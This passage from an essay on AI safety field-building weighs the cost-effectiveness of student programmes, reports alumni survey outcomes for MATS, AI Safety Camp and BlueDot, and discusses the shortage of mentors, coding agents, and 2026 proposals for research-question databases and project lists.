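The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, published in July 2023, estimates the benefits of student programmes in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less; an hour of a PhD student's time, for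 example, counts for a tenth of an hour of a scientist's.

The simplest example in the study is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working from two years after the programme until year 60. With the programme, that research is about safety. Without it, the research has no relevance to safety. The expected gain is

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs,

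or 58 QARYs per million dollars. The full model also allows for differences in ability, the chance that people leave AI, and the lower value of later work. It treats research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today.

| Programme | Cost | Estimated gain in QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a 10-day programme for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
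| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding one exceptional scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding one exceptional PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

These figures are uncertain because nobody followed the students through their careers, and the Center for AI Safety describes most of the assumptions as first-pass guesses made after "a short moment of thought". The student group, the closest of these programmes to what Kraus ran, ranks first if research loses value very quickly over time and joint last if it loses value very slowly. The study did not assess lists, and its method, especially the comparison with what students would have done anyway, is more useful than its ranking.

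Surveys of former participants record what they went on to do. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes, or 46% of the total, answered a survey, and 78% of those respondents were working on alignment. If none of the other alumni were, the share would be about 36%. A later survey with 123 respondents, which MATS (2026) analysed in a review of its admissions, found higher rates of work at AI safety organisations. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer.

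Participants who later work in the field might have done so without the programme. In its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research tried to estimate how many people became safety researchers because of the camp, where newcomers work on research projects in teams. The estimate was 4 out of 249 people, or 1.6%, if nobody who left the survey unanswered became a researcher because of the camp. Arb thought 7.9% was more reasonable and expected 5–10% from future camps.

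BlueDot's figures for its 2022 alignment course show the same gap. It counts 123 participants who now work roughly full-time on AI safety, but estimates that only 20 of them, about 6% of the 342 people it made offers to, would not be doing so without the course. It says it helped another 85 get there sooner. BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, a figure that would also include people who were already heading for such roles.

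The rates for a list are probably much lower. Arb's and BlueDot's participants had deadlines and other people to work with, while someone who opens Kraus's page may close it a minute later. MATS fellows also have mentors and funding, and many would have done well elsewhere, since MATS picks them carefully. About 120 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for the summer of 2026 received offers.

The alumni's own answers give more reason to think a list could help. In the MATS survey, 32 respondents named increased research or technical skill and 30 named a stronger résumé, and a finished project from Kraus's list could provide some of both. (According to the accompanying commentary, skills came up less often than connections and credentials, but skills have the highest count.) But the list does not provide the professional connections that 24 respondents named or the mentor's reference that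 21 named.

### The shortage of mentors

An obvious objection to Kraus's list is that beginners have plenty of ideas but too few people to judge their work. Kraus himself held a similar view. Commenting as JakubK on a possible rival to MATS, he concluded that such programmes lacked mentors rather than field builders (people who, like him, recruit and organise newcomers).

The shortage has lasted. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He found that organisations lacked senior people to supervise juniors, even when they had money to hire, so they looked for recruits who needed little supervision. They gave more weight to a recommendation from a known researcher who had worked with the candidate than to interviews or even publications, so an excellent project done alone may help a candidate less than a decent one done under a well-known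 mentor. Interviewees also wanted "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and scope them well. This is hard to learn without criticism.

Teichman's report is a synthesis of impressions, and MATS runs the kind of programme it favours. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, also describes senior people as scarce, but cautions that the only available sources are often outdated or unreliable.

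The best reply to the objection is that a list costs very little, so it doesn't have to help many people to be worth making. Suppose Kraus's list took $1,000 worth of his time (a made-up figure). It would have to produce 0.14 QARYs to match the Center for AI Safety's estimate for student groups. In the study's simple example, one extra safety scientist is worth about 2.9 QARYs after the 20% yearly discount, so the list would break even if it had a one-in-twenty chance of producing one from all its readers.

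That calculation leaves out the readers' time. If a hundred people each spent 20 hours on tasks that didn't suit them, they would lose 2,000 hours, or a full working year. A beginner's hour is worth much less than a scientist's in the model, but it is worth something. This is another reason to wish Kraus had annotated the entries.

A list can also help someone reach the point of applying for a mentor. For applicants to its experimental research track in 2026, MATS calculated

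score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

It multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant who scored 80 out of 100 for research, 70 for technical work and 60 for soft skills would get a total of 57.5 with distant experience and 73.5 with directly relevant experience. A good project in the right area could therefore raise the total a lot, if the language models grading the application classified it as relevant experience.

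Christopher Clay looked at 647 participants and alumni of nine late-stage fellowships and found that only 12% had done a different one beforehand. The rest may have prepared through degrees, jobs, courses or their own projects. Lists like Kraus's could have helped some of them, but the data don't show whether they did.

In an August 2026 EA Forum post, Helena Tran described the same gap among generalists, people who run events, recruit, or start organisations. Tran says that by far the largest drop-off comes between learning the background and building a good enough record to get into a fellowship, and blames poor coordination and a lack of accountability and community. More project ideas would not fix these problems, though Tran's post offers some, along with a platform where people can take on projects together.

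### Coding agents and replication exercises

Several of Kraus's entries are exercises in implementing or replicating a paper. In 2023 most of the work was writing and debugging code, which AI agents can now do. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* recommends using them for all the coding in a 30-hour research sprint. (To vibe-code is to describe what you want and let the AI write the program.) The post says that writing every line yourself is sometimes appropriate, but not in a short sprint.

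This makes the difference between an exercise and a project more important. Letting an agent write the code does little harm when the goal is to find out whether a published result holds for a new model, but someone rebuilding BERT to learn how it works would miss most of what the exercise teaches.

Newcomers may still need the skills that such exercises teach. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and end up with programs that someone has to rewrite. They also expected demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. If they are right, newcomers will benefit more from practice in checking results than from learning to produce them quickly.

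Replicating safety research is still common. BlueDot Impact has made 77 small grants totaling over $50,000, mostly to its course participants and facilitators. Most of the grants paid for computing power and model access so that people could run evaluations, train small models or replicate safety research.

### Proposals from 2026

In June 2026 Lloyd Rhodes-Brandon proposed a regularly updated, highly visual database of AI safety research questions, with the latest progress on each. A second database would track how many people were working on each proposed way of reducing AI risks, and for how long. Rhodes-Brandon thought AI could do most of the collecting and sorting, but worried that the databases might help people who want to work against the AI safety community.

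Such a database would show readers which questions had gone out of date, as many of Nanda's did. It would help beginners less, because they also need to know how hard a question is and what a good attempt looks like, and a count of new papers would not tell them either.

The same year, Austin Chen, who works on the funding platform Manifund, called for a return of big project lists. Chen often met people who were excited to work on AI safety but didn't know what to do, and remembered the lists of the Future Fund, a large donor that collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. Chen's own list has 16 ideas, including a prize modelled on the Nobel, a conference for at least 2,000 newcomers, and a public evaluator of AI safety charities. Most would suit a founder better than a student. Chen warns that coming up with ideas is easy compared with carrying them out, and advises readers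 to look for actions they could take without anyone's permission.
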